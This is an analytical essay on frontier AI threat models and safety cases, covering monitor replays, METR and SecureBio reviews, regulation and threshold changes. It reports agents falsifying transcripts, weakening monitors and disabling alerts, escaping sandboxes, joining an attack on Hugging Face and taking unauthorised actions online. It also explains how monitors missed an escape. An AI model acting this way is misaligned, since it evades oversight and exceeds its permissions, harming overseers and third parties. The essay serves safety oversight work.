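The replay cannot show how well the monitors would detect a different kind of escape. OpenAI expanded them after studying the incident, so the replay resembles testing a model on its own training examples. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* treats how well the company's measurements carry over to unfamiliar situations as a central research problem. The monitoring system makes some allowance for this. Its first layer checks for suspicious patterns inside the model, and OpenAI also sends the next layer a random 5 per cent of the activity that the first does not flag, in case it has missed something new.

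The recorded agents also could not react to the new monitors. METR found that agents had researched how to falsify their own transcripts because they expected the scorer to read them, and that this made about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated inaccurate in places. The changes were small, and OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors see. But agents that knew about a monitor might put the same effort into deceiving it. In October, OpenAI disclosed that agents working on two internal coding tasks had weakened a monitoring system and turned off its alerts, and the company had no satisfying explanation for this (Ghaffary, 2026, *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior*).

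A replay also doesn't test how staff respond to alarms. If monitors flag 95 per cent of escapes and staff stop the run in time in half of those cases, together they prevent about 48 per cent of the resulting harm, and even perfect monitors would raise that figure to only 50. A monitor that raised an alarm every half hour would have passed the replay, but its false alarms would soon have taught staff to ignore it.

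Anthropic's version of this exercise had a less favourable result. Its new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour in its three main incidents. But a second set of monitors, which read transcripts afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 case, the one that worried Anthropic most, because the model's written reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. Two layers of monitoring that both rely on the model's own account are therefore less independent than they appear.

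The September incident is better evidence for OpenAI's monitors than the replay, because they caught a real escape that they had not been shown in advance. But it is only one case, and a system that catches half of all escapes would have had an even chance of catching it. The company also learns about escapes largely through its monitors, so a list of detected incidents will tend to overstate how reliable they are. Staging escapes without telling the people who build or watch the monitors would give a fairer estimate of both detection and response.

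### Whether threat modelling failed

Many news outlets described OpenAI's models in July as "going rogue". Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, objected the day after the disclosure. In posts quoted by Common Dreams, Khlaaf argued that such language leads people to confuse autonomy with a faulty reward function when an AI is doing a task its developers directed it to do, using access they gave it. Khlaaf added that very few people understand the limits of sandboxing or of the tools developers give these systems.

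Security practitioners have made a similar argument. In *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, McKerchar calls the OpenAI case "more of a containment story than an attacker story" and thinks that long-established security practices still determine the outcome.

Much of the later evidence supports them. Agents in the July tests shared credentials, OpenAI gave them tasks that may have been impossible, and staff did not follow up alerts. Anthropic had not checked a network connection. OpenAI's preliminary experiments also suggest that a model's tendency to attack outside infrastructure could fall more than 100-fold when it runs with the instructions and software that customers use. A Hugging Face employee who helped investigate the break-in told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

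The word "rogue" can also lead reviewers to look for the wrong problem, because it suggests a model with a hidden purpose of its own. OpenAI's agents were trying to get a passing score, and Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task in its four incidents. A safety case that argued only that a model had no secret goals would not have covered the OpenAI agents' behavior or Anthropic's incidents.

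But Khlaaf's point about sandboxes makes the failure of threat modelling look worse. If sandboxes have real and poorly understood limits, a developer that relies on one needs evidence that it will hold against the model inside it. OpenAI could easily have foreseen the danger, because it had studied reward hacking for a decade and by late May one of its teams had watched agents get online. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* adds that the day before the Hugging Face disclosure, OpenAI had reported withdrawing another internal model, which had gone online and published test results against instructions. The company knew the main parts of the pathway but had not used that knowledge to revise the assumptions behind its tests.

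Failed containment does not explain some of the models' behaviour in this episode. METR found that agents joined the attack on Hugging Face while recognising that it was outside their task, so it is hard to say that they were only using the access OpenAI had given them. On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute reported another incident, which did not involve a failed sandbox. The institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access for a cybersecurity test, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions online. Many customers' agents need internet access to be useful. For these agents, a developer needs evidence of what the model does when its task is impossible and a forbidden route is open, which sandbox tests cannot provide.

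## Who checks the assumptions

Preparing for an outside review can expose a mistaken assumption before the reviewer reads anything. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company found the January break-in only while gathering transcripts for METR.

In most outside checks on AI models, an evaluator runs the model and reports the results. An evaluator who has only the model cannot find out whether a novice would need months of help, or whether every contractor's messages pass through a filter.

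### What a reviewer needs

In October 2026, Anthropic set out four conditions for outside evaluators, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Evaluators need expertise, including the ability to tell when a test has gone wrong, for example because a model is only pretending to be aligned. They also need financial and operational independence from the company, access to the models and to information about training and safeguards, and the freedom to publish their findings. A day earlier, METR had proposed more specific terms, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. It wanted developers to allow private staff interviews and timely publication, and to disclose redactions and limits on access.

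Reviewers of threat models particularly need the unredacted text. In its report on Opus 4.6, Anthropic says it redacts text that would directly increase the risk of misuse, or that would reveal commercial secrets without enough public benefit. The first reason often applies to threat models, since a detailed route to a weapon could help an attacker. For example, Anthropic withholds one of its eight routes to sustained help with biological weapons, so the public cannot judge whether that route is as unlikely as the company thinks.

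A developer can also withhold evidence without redacting anything. Anthropic made no redactions that it asked METR to comment on in its February section on automated research. But METR noted that the section relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal tests and monitoring for signs of acceleration. A reviewer with only the full text could not have checked that evidence.

Expert opinion is the main evidence for many assumptions about attackers. For instance, Anthropic says its view that attackers need months of help comes from consultations with experts. To judge that view, a reviewer would need to know who the experts were, what Anthropic asked them, how much they disagreed and whether they answered separately.

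Interviews can uncover assumptions that nobody wrote down. Anthropic did not consider its contractor platforms in the February report, so even an unredacted copy would not have revealed that the biology classifiers were off on those platforms. A reviewer might have found out by asking the people who ran them which safeguards applied. Interviews should be private because employees may be reluctant to contradict their employer in front of a manager.

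Reviewers' freedom to publish matters because a developer's veto can distort the public record even if every reviewer is honest. Suppose ten reviewers assess a safety case and three conclude that a critical assumption lacks support. If the developer blocks two of those three reviews, the public sees seven favourable reviews out of eight (88 per cent) instead of seven out of ten (70 per cent).

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

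METR has reviewed Anthropic's arguments repeatedly, with different access each time. The table compares five of these reviews.

| Published | Subject | What METR could use | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Sabotage by Opus 4 | Evidence beyond the published report | Anthropic revised the report and its threat models |
| March 2026 | Sabotage by Opus 4.6 | Unredacted report, draft internal review, answers to questions | Anthropic revised the report |
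| May 2026 | Automated research, February report | Non-public material, draft internal review, answers to questions | Anthropic planned changes to the section |
| October 2026 | Misalignment, August report | Anthropic's internal version of the report | METR published without redactions |
| November 2026 | Automated research, August report | Private version of the report and extensive non-public data | METR questioned Anthropic's judgement on a threshold |

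The 2025 pilot had the clearest effect on a threat model. METR and Anthropic's internal stress-testing team took part in several rounds of revision. Afterwards, Anthropic wrote that drafting the report and working with the two teams had led it to "substantially revise our threat models", but it did not say how much of the change was due to METR.

A reviewer who works closely with a developer may end up judging an argument that includes the reviewer's own suggestions. In March 2026, METR dealt with this problem by publishing one review of the Opus 4.6 report it first received and another of the revised report. METR recommended that people read its review of the original.

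METR also published two versions of its May review. In the first, METR concluded that Anthropic's section on automated research did not adequately support its own conclusion. That version makes it easier for readers to see how much of the final argument Anthropic produced only after METR objected.

For both reports, Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions from METR. METR also assessed the redactions in the Opus 4.6 report and tried to mark each place where its conclusions relied on non-public evidence. These marks show readers which conclusions they cannot check for themselves.

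The October review was much more limited. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the reviewers called their work "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change any of their conclusions in response to its feedback. However, they had no independent way to find facts that the company had left out.

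METR had far more access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. It agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models covered by the August report was low. But it thought that by 15 July those models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for faster AI progress, whereas Anthropic had judged that they had not. Anthropic's stock-market filing that month does not settle the disagreement, because it relied on expectations about future models.

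The October and November reviews covered different subjects, so comparing them does not prove that more access leads to more disagreement. But access was especially valuable for the November review, because people outside Anthropic have little way to measure how fast its research is going. METR could disclose whether Anthropic had used its right to redact and whether the findings depended significantly on redacted information, and it described every redaction that was important to its conclusions.

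### Employee-level access

On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company computers, office space and similar access to internal tools as its own risk assessment teams. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that METR can publish its assessments of risks, incidents and safety practices without prior approval. Anthropic can still require redactions in a few predefined categories, but METR can say publicly whether it thinks they were justified.

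The agreement belongs to the highest of three tiers. In the lowest tier, evaluators carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish. In the middle tier, they get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that only METR has reached the top tier so far.

Even the top tier excludes customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture. Architecture could matter to a threat model because it may affect how much a model can reason without writing anything down. Anthropic's argument that models cannot hide misbehaviour depends partly on the extent of this unwritten reasoning. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic worries about leaks because evaluators may also work for its competitors, but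 it generally tries to share architectural details when the stakes justify it. METR keeps the team separate, so its researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see what the team sees.

Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place examiners inside large banks, though it admits the comparison is imperfect. One important difference is that banks do not choose their examiners. A Reuters story carried by NDTV reports that experts worry about independence because Anthropic and OpenAI decide who reviews them. Reuters had also reported that both companies sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, although Anthropic had since become more open in negotiations.

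METR also investigated the Hugging Face break-in at OpenAI. In February and March 2026, it ran a pilot assessment of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, according to URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*. Assessing a whole company can cover assumptions that apply to several models, such as how well staff monitor internal agents.

### SecureBio and the biological threat model

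SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation that wrote Anthropic's virology test, published a pilot review of the February risk report. By mid-October, it was reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August report. SecureBio is in the lowest access tier, so it needs Anthropic's approval to publish the new review. NDTV reports that after this review, Anthropic will consider giving it more access and more freedom to publish.

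SecureBio has the expertise to question the assumptions in that chapter, such as how long an attacker needs help and which attackers the safeguards should stop. Checking only the model's test scores would leave these assumptions unexamined.

SecureBio advised Anthropic on the original threat model, so its agreement as a reviewer is weaker support than agreement from specialists who had no part in that work. Anthropic could add one such specialist as a second reviewer.

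The outside reviewers of Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 assessment pointed to SecureBio's work as a model for reviewing major releases. They wanted a third party to see all the non-public data behind a risk decision, get answers to follow-up questions and publish a conclusion.

### The review that Claude wrote

Anthropic also asked Claude Mythos 5 to check, before publication, whether the misalignment section of the August report misrepresented, omitted or unnecessarily redacted what the company knew. The model had access to the company's code, internal documents and many of its Slack channels. It finished the review in 24 minutes, according to The Next Web.

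Claude first disclosed a conflict of interest, as a Claude model reviewing an assessment of Claude models. It called the section candid and largely faithful to what Anthropic believed. Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité* adds that Claude found no statement it thought the writers knew to be false.

Claude also criticised one passage as "more reassuring than the full record supports". The passage relied on a mechanism for excluding data, but the mechanism had repeatedly failed to exclude a collection of alignment research. Some evaluations had also leaked into the training data. These failures matter because a model trained on descriptions of its tests may recognise them more easily.

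Claude also criticized Anthropic for completely redacting an incident that Claude considered among the most informative about the model's alignment. Claude argued that the company could have published a less detailed account. The review also revealed that senior people at Anthropic had disagreed about whether to raise the risk rating. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and said the first two would have been worth addressing in more detail if there had been more time.

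Claude's criticisms are more useful than its praise. Staff can check the records to see whether the data mechanism failed, without relying on Claude. But the favourable verdict depends on trusting Claude, and the section under review is about whether Claude models can be trusted. If Anthropic were wrong that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, a misaligned reviewer might approve a misleading report or mention only minor problems.

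Claude's task was also mainly to compare the report with what Anthropic knew and believed. A company can accurately describe a mistaken belief, so this kind of review can show that the report is candid without showing that the threat model is right. A developer could make such reviews more informative by adding several false assumptions to a draft, removing several necessary ones, and counting how many of these errors the model finds. It could also give the same draft to another company's model, which would reduce the conflict of interest, although models from different companies may miss some of the same errors.

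### Who can require a review

Anthropic's policy commits only weakly to outside review. As thezvi notes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the company promised to work towards a practice of seeking comprehensive, public external review of its risk reports.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has the authority to request an outside review of these reports. The Next Web and thezvi noted in August that it had not done so for the August report, and thezvi thought it should at least request one next time. Anthropic itself made the evaluator agreements it announced in October, and they do not replace a request from the Trust. A body separate from management could request a review that management would rather avoid and specify which assumptions the reviewer must examine.

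### How developers' frameworks scored

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, published by researchers from SaferAI in December 2025, graded the policies of 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each company and criterion, the researchers gave a score, quotations from the policy, their reasoning and suggestions for improvement.

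Overall scores ranged from 34 per cent for Anthropic to 8 per cent for Cohere. The researchers also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score a company would get if it matched the best existing policy on every criterion.

| Area | Median score | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Risk identification, including risk modelling | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% |
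| Risk governance, including audits | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

Most of the 12 companies scored close to zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks. All scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk they would tolerate, which makes it hard to say when a wrong assumption should change a decision. Seven scored zero even on internal audits. A company that combined its peers' best governance practices would score high, which suggests that companies could improve their oversight quickly by copying each other.

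These scores measure what companies wrote, and may not reflect what they do. The researchers also graded whether a commitment was present rather than how good it was, so a company could score well on risk modelling with a detailed but mistaken threat model. The benchmark came from earlier work by one of the researchers, and other experts might weight the criteria differently. Several companies, including Anthropic and Google DeepMind, have since revised their policies.

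### What the rules require

A developer may have to describe its threat model but not show that it is right. The three main sets of rules differ on this point.

| | Threat models | Outside checks | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Model the risks and justify accepting what remains | Independent outside evaluation, with exceptions | Voluntary to sign, but a way to show compliance with the EU AI Act |
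| California's SB 53 | Publish how the company assesses and manages catastrophic risk | Describe how the company uses third parties | Law, with fines of up to $1 million per violation |
| White House accord | No reported duty to justify a threat model | Independent evaluations | Voluntary |

The EU Code comes closest to requiring a developer to justify its threat model. Companies that sign it must develop scenarios for how serious harm could occur and model them with up-to-date methods. They must then give the EU AI Office a detailed justification for accepting the remaining risk, including the foreseeable conditions that would invalidate that justification. A developer could hardly do this well without identifying its critical assumptions. But the Code does not require separate proof of each assumption, and the full justification goes to the AI Office rather than the public.

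The Code also allows exceptions to outside evaluation, such as when a model is similarly safe to one that has already been through the process, or when the developer cannot find a qualified evaluator. And an evaluator could confirm that a model fails a test without asking whether the test represents the right attacker.

SB 53 mainly requires disclosure. Large developers must publish a framework that includes their approach to risks from using models internally, and must summarise their assessments when they release a new frontier model. They must also describe how they use outside assessors, but they do not have to hire any. A company could therefore comply by accurately describing a poorly supported threat model.

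The fines apply to breaches of a company's own framework, among other violations, although what counts as a breach remains legally unclear, according to the SaferAI study. Fining companies for breaking their own commitments gives them a reason to write vague ones. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi relays AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin's criticism that, alongside its main policy, Anthropic created a weaker compliance framework with no binding provisions on internal use.

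Six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, signed the White House accord in September 2026. On 3 December, Reuters reported that they had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month, with minimum standards for internal controls due by 31 January. Such audits could catch some serious failures, such as a classifier that does not run where the company says it does. To check the threat model as well, auditors would need instructions to examine why the company chose a particular attacker, pathway and safeguard.

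## Telling a supported threat model from a doctrine

An auditor who asks why a company assumed a particular attacker will usually get a reasonable answer. The auditor then has to judge whether the company would drop the assumption if the evidence went against it. If not, the assumption is a doctrine. Safety engineers learned from the loss of a military aircraft in 2006 how a doctrine can form inside a safety case.

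### How "safe anyway" gets into a safety case

In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan soon after mid-air refuelling, killing all 14 people on board. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, and the Ministry of Defence had recently finished a safety case for the aircraft. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official Nimrod Review (2009), concluded that a careful safety case would have found the design flaws behind the fire. But the people preparing the Nimrod's safety case widely assumed that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for over 30 years, so they treated the work as paperwork. BAE Systems left about 40 per cent of the hazards open and 30 per cent unclassified, and the ministry still accepted the result. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) cites the Nimrod as a warning of what happens when a company adopts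 safety cases without the way of thinking behind them.

The flying record was real evidence, but weaker than it looked. If a type of aircraft makes 30,000 flights without a fire (an invented number), the chance of a fire could still be as high as 1 in 10,000 per flight, at 95 per cent confidence. Engineers added air-to-air refuelling only in 1982, so the earlier flights provided no evidence about its dangers. AI developers replace their models every few months, so most of a clean record comes from models they no longer rely on.

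Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, warned in a 2011 paper that safety cases encourage confirmation bias. People whose job is to show that a system is safe will mostly look for evidence that it is. A team that runs 20 tests and reports only the 15 favourable ones can produce a long and accurate document about a system that failed a quarter of its tests. She recommends that engineers look for ways the system could be unsafe.

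An assumption about attackers can also become doctrine without anyone defending it. A team adopts it provisionally because the team needs something to design for. Other teams build classifiers, tests and reward programmes around it, and later reports copy the wording. By then, dropping the assumption would mean redoing much of that work, while keeping it requires no extra work until something goes wrong.

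### Greenblatt's objection to safety cases

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, thinks that safety cases invite this bias. In comments quoted in *Should the AI Safety Community Prioritize Safety Cases*, Greenblatt objects to "putting researchers in the frame of trying to argue why a model is safe". Greenblatt also expects companies to go ahead even without a convincing safety case, so a test designed for a safety case may be of little use if a bad result would not change what anyone does. Greenblatt thinks developers should instead report risks and collect clear evidence of danger.

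One reader replied on Redwood Research's blog that calling the document a risk report would hardly change what its writers say about extreme dangers. Anthropic's experience supports this. The company calls its documents risk reports, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) promises significant effort to investigate "the case for risk". Yet METR found that the February report's section on automated research did not adequately support its reassuring conclusion.

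Joshua Clymer, who helped develop the method for AI, said in the same survey that writing safety cases had improved his thinking by drawing his attention to problems that are too rare to appear in tests but common enough to occur in real use. For example, a test of 10,000 conversations has a 90 per cent chance of missing a failure that occurs once in 100,000, but that failure would occur about 1,000 times in 100 million conversations. Even so, Clymer thinks risk reports are a better policy goal in the near term, partly because safety cases take more work.

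Feakins and colleagues argue that Greenblatt's criticism applies to "paper safety", not to a safety case that engineers build up throughout development. They are also sceptical of "risk cases", which argue that a system is dangerous, because the Ministry of Defence has considered and rejected that method.

Feakins and colleagues are right about what a safety case should be, but the Nimrod safety case shows that an industry with long experience can still produce a bad one. Greenblatt's objection is therefore a good reason to check how a developer treats evidence against its own argument, whatever it calls the document.

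### Six tests for an assumption

A reviewer can ask six questions about any assumption in a threat model:

1. Has the developer stated it?
2. Can a reader trace its source?
3. Does it predict something that could turn out false?
4. Has someone with a reason to break it tried?
5. Is there a fallback if it fails?
6. Has contrary evidence changed it?

**Stating the assumption.** Outsiders cannot check an assumption that a company has not written down. Definitions often contain unstated assumptions. Habli and colleagues discuss a capability defined as significantly enabling a non-expert to develop known biological threats. Besides a capable model, this definition requires a non-expert who wants to cause harm and can get the necessary resources. A developer can technically state its assumptions by listing 60 of them in an appendix without marking the critical ones, but readers also need to know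 which conclusion would fail if each assumption were false.

Tracing an assumption to its source shows how much the evidence supports it. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* cites a 2026 US intelligence assessment that several states likely maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes. The assessment is good evidence that capable attackers exist, but it does not show that they need Claude. A developer can easily appear to pass this test by citing a respectable source for a slightly different claim.

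Numbers need sources too. thezvi reports the estimates behind Anthropic's August assessment of novel weapons:

| Step | Anthropic's estimate |
|---|---|
| A given threat actor tries to develop one | 1–10% |
| The attempt succeeds | 1–10% |
| Someone uses or accidentally releases the weapon, per decade | 5–20% |

With ten threat actors, multiplying the high ends of the ranges gives 10 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2, or 2 per cent a decade, and multiplying the low ends gives 1 in 20,000. These match the highest and lowest overall estimates that thezvi quotes, so a reader can reconstruct the arithmetic, although the number of actors is a guess. The inputs are harder to justify. thezvi asks whether the chance of success should depend on how much AI helps, and thinks large states would be much more likely to try if they expected to succeed.

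An assumption can guide a decision only if some possible result would contradict it. Anthropic made a useful prediction of this kind about whether AI can replace its researchers. Its CoBench test measures how often a model finds the root cause of problems the company has already solved. According to thezvi, Anthropic thinks a model that scores 85 per cent could fully substitute for its research staff, and its internal Model 2 scored 62.8 per cent. If a model reaches 85 per cent and still cannot do the job, Anthropic will learn that the test was a poor measure.

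A developer can defeat the purpose of a prediction by choosing one that could hardly fail, or by dropping a measure once a model passes it. Letting outsiders choose the question helps. US Representative Casar's office (2026) asked Anthropic whether it could affirm that the three break-ins it had found during cybersecurity tests were the only ones. There was a fourth, so answering "yes" would have been wrong.

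A threat model is better supported if someone has tried to break its assumptions, because people who want an assumption to hold tend to stop looking for flaws too early. Anthropic let a METR employee search for weaknesses in the monitoring of its internal AI agents. The employee found several new ones, but none as severe as those Anthropic already knew about. thezvi first took this as good news, then realised it meant Anthropic already knew of worse weaknesses.

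Testers may also test the wrong claim. Hundreds of people have tried to find jailbreaks that work across many questions, which tests whether such jailbreaks are hard to find but not whether an attacker needs one. Anthropic pays for jailbreaks, and it could also pay for good evidence that one of its assumptions about attackers is false.

A safety case should have a fallback that limits the harm if an assumption fails. In *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, a speaker who worked on Anthropic's argument describes an early plan for three largely independent arguments: the model would be unable to commit catastrophic sabotage, it would not intend to, and staff would stop it if it tried. The speaker says this does not quite work with current models. If each argument had a 10 per cent chance of failing and the failures were independent, the chance of all three failing would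 be 1 in 1,000. If one cause, such as a model that hides its behaviour well, could defeat all three, the chance could be close to 10 per cent.

A fallback that nobody has tested may also fail in practice. In September, a training run that OpenAI expected to stop automatically did not stop.

The most direct way to tell a supported assumption from a doctrine is to look at how the developer responds to contrary evidence. Anthropic several times believed it had removed almost every way for a model's written reasoning to affect its rewards in training, then found more. The company estimates that the problem affected 0.2 per cent of training episodes for Claude Opus 4.6 and 5.1 per cent for Mythos Preview. Publishing those figures counts in its favour. But after several discoveries, it should assume that some of these routes remain, and rely less on written reasoning until it has evidence that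 they are gone.

A developer can appear to respond to contrary evidence by changing a rating while making the same decisions as before, and an assumption that never changes may simply be right. A reviewer should therefore look for a case where strong evidence against the assumption appeared and check what the developer did next.

### The attacker that nuclear plants must defend against

In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission sets the threat model for nuclear operators instead of letting them choose their own. This "design basis threat" describes the attackers that a plant must be able to defend against, including their weapons, skills and possible help from insiders. The commission publishes a general version and keeps the details secret. It made the threat more demanding after the attacks of September 2001, and it oversees a mock attack on each nuclear power plant at least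 once every three years.

This system has clear advantages over letting each company define its own attacker. Plants have a common standard, and regular mock attacks test their defences against the official attacker. However, these tests cannot show that the official attacker is realistic.

In 2006, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined how the commission had revised the definition. It found the process generally logical, but it also found that the commission's staff had changed some recommendations after the nuclear industry objected, including to certain weapons. The commission attributed the changes to further analysis of intelligence. The auditors thought the process made it look as if the commission had considered what the industry could feasibly defend against instead of what terrorists could do. Anthropic's exclusion of the strongest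 attackers has a similar weakness, because the company justifies it by the limits of its own security.

US nuclear operators do not have to defend against an attack by an enemy state, because national defence is the government's responsibility. But when an AI company excludes state-backed hackers from its safety case, no one else automatically becomes responsible for defending against them.

An official threat model for AI could specify an attacker's training, budget, time and access to AI models. Anthropic already thinks third parties should probably decide which developers have to make safety arguments and whether those arguments are adequate. A regulator would have to revise the threat model much more often than it would for nuclear plants, since a new AI model can change what an attacker can do within months. It would also have to keep looking for attackers the threat model doesn't cover,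 or the threat model could become a doctrine for the whole industry.

### Precautions and alarming assumptions

A precaution is a decision to act as if something were true without concluding that it is. Anthropic describes the stronger safeguards it gave Claude Opus 4 as a precaution in this sense.

A precaution can make sense even if the assumption behind it is probably false. Suppose a safeguard costs $20 million in lost benefits and would prevent $10 billion of harm if a model is dangerous. The safeguard is worth its cost if the model has more than a 0.2 per cent chance of being dangerous. A developer could therefore be 99 per cent sure that the model is harmless and still be right to use the safeguard.

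This reasoning needs a limit, because a large enough catastrophe could justify almost any cost. Feakins and colleagues point to the principle in British safety regulation that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable", which lets an operator stop adding safeguards when the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement in safety.

A precaution becomes a doctrine when people treat the decision to take it as evidence of the threat. If a developer restricts a model because it might be dangerous, a later report should not cite the restriction as proof that the model is dangerous. The developer can guard against this by recording what it does not know and what result would lead it to remove the restriction.

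The same six tests apply to alarming assumptions, such as the claim that current models could help novices make a biological weapon. The large laboratory trial found no significant benefit from models available in mid-2025. A developer can fairly answer that newer models are more capable, but if it gives that answer after every trial, no trial can count against the claim. The developer should say in advance which model it would test, how large the trial would be, and what result would lead it to loosen its safeguards.

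Unsupported alarm can do harm. Anthropic's example is captopril, a blood-pressure drug that scientists developed by studying toxic parts of snake venom. Safeguards that block all work on toxins could delay similar medicines. A developer may also have a commercial reason to exaggerate, since calling its model dangerously capable advertises what the model can do. Anthropic's alarm does not appear to be a doctrine, because The Next Web reports that the company loosened the biology safeguards on a public model this year.

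The harm a mistake could cause should affect how much evidence a developer needs before it acts. A small chance of mass deaths can justify a temporary restriction, while a claim that a model is safe enough to release needs much stronger evidence. In both cases, the developer should be able to say what would change its mind.

### When a developer rewords a threshold

A developer can also respond to inconvenient evidence by changing its capability threshold. Until May 2026, Anthropic's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons covered AI that could "significantly help" threat actors. It now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for the scarce human expertise that Anthropic considers the main barrier.

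The Next Web reports that in August, Anthropic said its models may provide significant uplift to relevant threat actors but do not meet the reworded threshold. It would have been much harder to say that they fell short under the old wording.

Good arguments support the change. "Significantly help" is vague, and any model that is good at biology will help skilled people work faster, so that threshold cannot separate dangerous models from other useful ones. The new version specifies the team, the work and the missing expertise, so a reviewer has more to check. thezvi also points out that companies would never write strict rules if they could never relax them. Anthropic did not use the new wording to remove its safeguards, and it put very strict biology classifiers on its newest models.

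The first objection to the change is its timing. Anthropic changed the threshold when its models were close to it, which let the company report that they had not crossed it. thezvi argues that companies should sometimes honour a threshold even when they think a result should not count, because they will be tempted to find excuses when they want to release a model. Companies should need especially strong reasons to change a rule when a decision is pending.

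The new wording also covers fewer kinds of help. Suppose ten teams already have a world-leading specialist, and a model raises each team's yearly chance of making a novel weapon from 1 to 2 per cent. Five other teams have no specialist, and the model raises each team's chance from 0.1 to 1 per cent. The model adds 0.1 expected weapons a year through the first group and 0.045 through the second, but the threshold covers only the second kind of help, where the model substitutes for a specialist. thezvi considers this a reasonable main scenario but worries about looking at nothing else.

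Anthropic's changelog lets a reviewer check whether its revisions tend to go in one direction. The table leaves out the complete rewrite of February 2026.

| Date | Change | Anthropic's reason | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | The threshold for autonomous replication became a checkpoint for further tests | The original level did not require the stronger safeguards | Harder to trigger safeguards |
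| October 2024 | New threshold for AI research | Rapid progress could outpace safety work | New trigger |
| March 2025 | New threshold for help to moderately resourced state weapons programmes | To clarify when a model needs more than the existing safeguards | New trigger |
| April 2026 | "Doubling" refers to AI progress, not researchers' productivity | Readers could interpret the old wording in two ways | Harder to meet than under the other reading |
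| May 2026 | Novel weapons: from "significantly help" to "functionally substitute" | To better track the threat | Harder to meet |
| July 2026 | A steady overall pace does not count, even if AI is speeding up research | Progress might continue at the same pace | Harder to meet |

Anthropic's 2024 change to its autonomous replication threshold drew the same kind of criticism. A commenter on *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy* asked why Anthropic had made a much more dangerous ability the trigger for stronger safeguards when the original one was already concerning. Anthropic explained that it had set the original threshold before it understood the threat well.

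All three changes in 2026 made a threshold harder to meet, which is a reason for suspicion but not proof of bias. If each change had been equally likely to make a threshold easier or harder to meet, all three would have made it harder one time in eight. Even after two revisions to the threshold for AI research, Anthropic announced in November that it had met that threshold.

The new weapons wording is a better definition of one serious threat, but Anthropic should have added it without removing the old one. When a developer changes a threshold, it should report how its current models do under both versions and, where possible, start using the new one only after the next release decision.

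### Five assumptions compared

The table applies the six tests to five assumptions from earlier sections. The last row is a judgement that new evidence could change. The assumption that attackers need months of help may be true, but it comes closest to a doctrine because Anthropic relies on it heavily, has published little support for it, and has not reported a direct test of it.

| Test | Models could help novices make known biological weapons | Attackers need months of help | Scarce expertise is the main barrier to novel weapons | Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities | Test environments keep models offline |
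|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated? | Yes | Yes | Yes, in the threshold | Yes, as Claim 1 | Partly: Anthropic told its models so |
| Traceable source? | Partly: some trials are public | Weak: unnamed experts | Weak: mostly expert judgement | Yes: tests of hiding and sabotage | No: nobody had checked the connection |
| Could turn out false? | Yes, in laboratory trials | Yes, but nobody has reported the right trial | Hard to test safely | Partly: no failing score set in advance | Yes, with a simple check |
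| Has someone tried to break it? | Yes: independent researchers | Not directly: testers look for jailbreaks | Partly: outside reviewers questioned the evidence | Yes: METR and Anthropic's testers | Not deliberately before July 2026 |
| Fallback? | Trusted users can get access if safeguards are too strict | Partly: classifiers also block short requests | Partly: strict biology classifiers | Weak: many other claims depend on it | Very little before July 2026 |
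| Changed by evidence? | Yes: safeguards tightened and loosened | No reported change | No: the new threshold still relies on it | Partly: more doubt, but the claim remains | Yes, but only after break-ins |
| Judgement | A precaution with growing support | Closest to a doctrine | Plausible, with thin support | Supported, but less securely as models improve | Contradicted; developers have added more layers |
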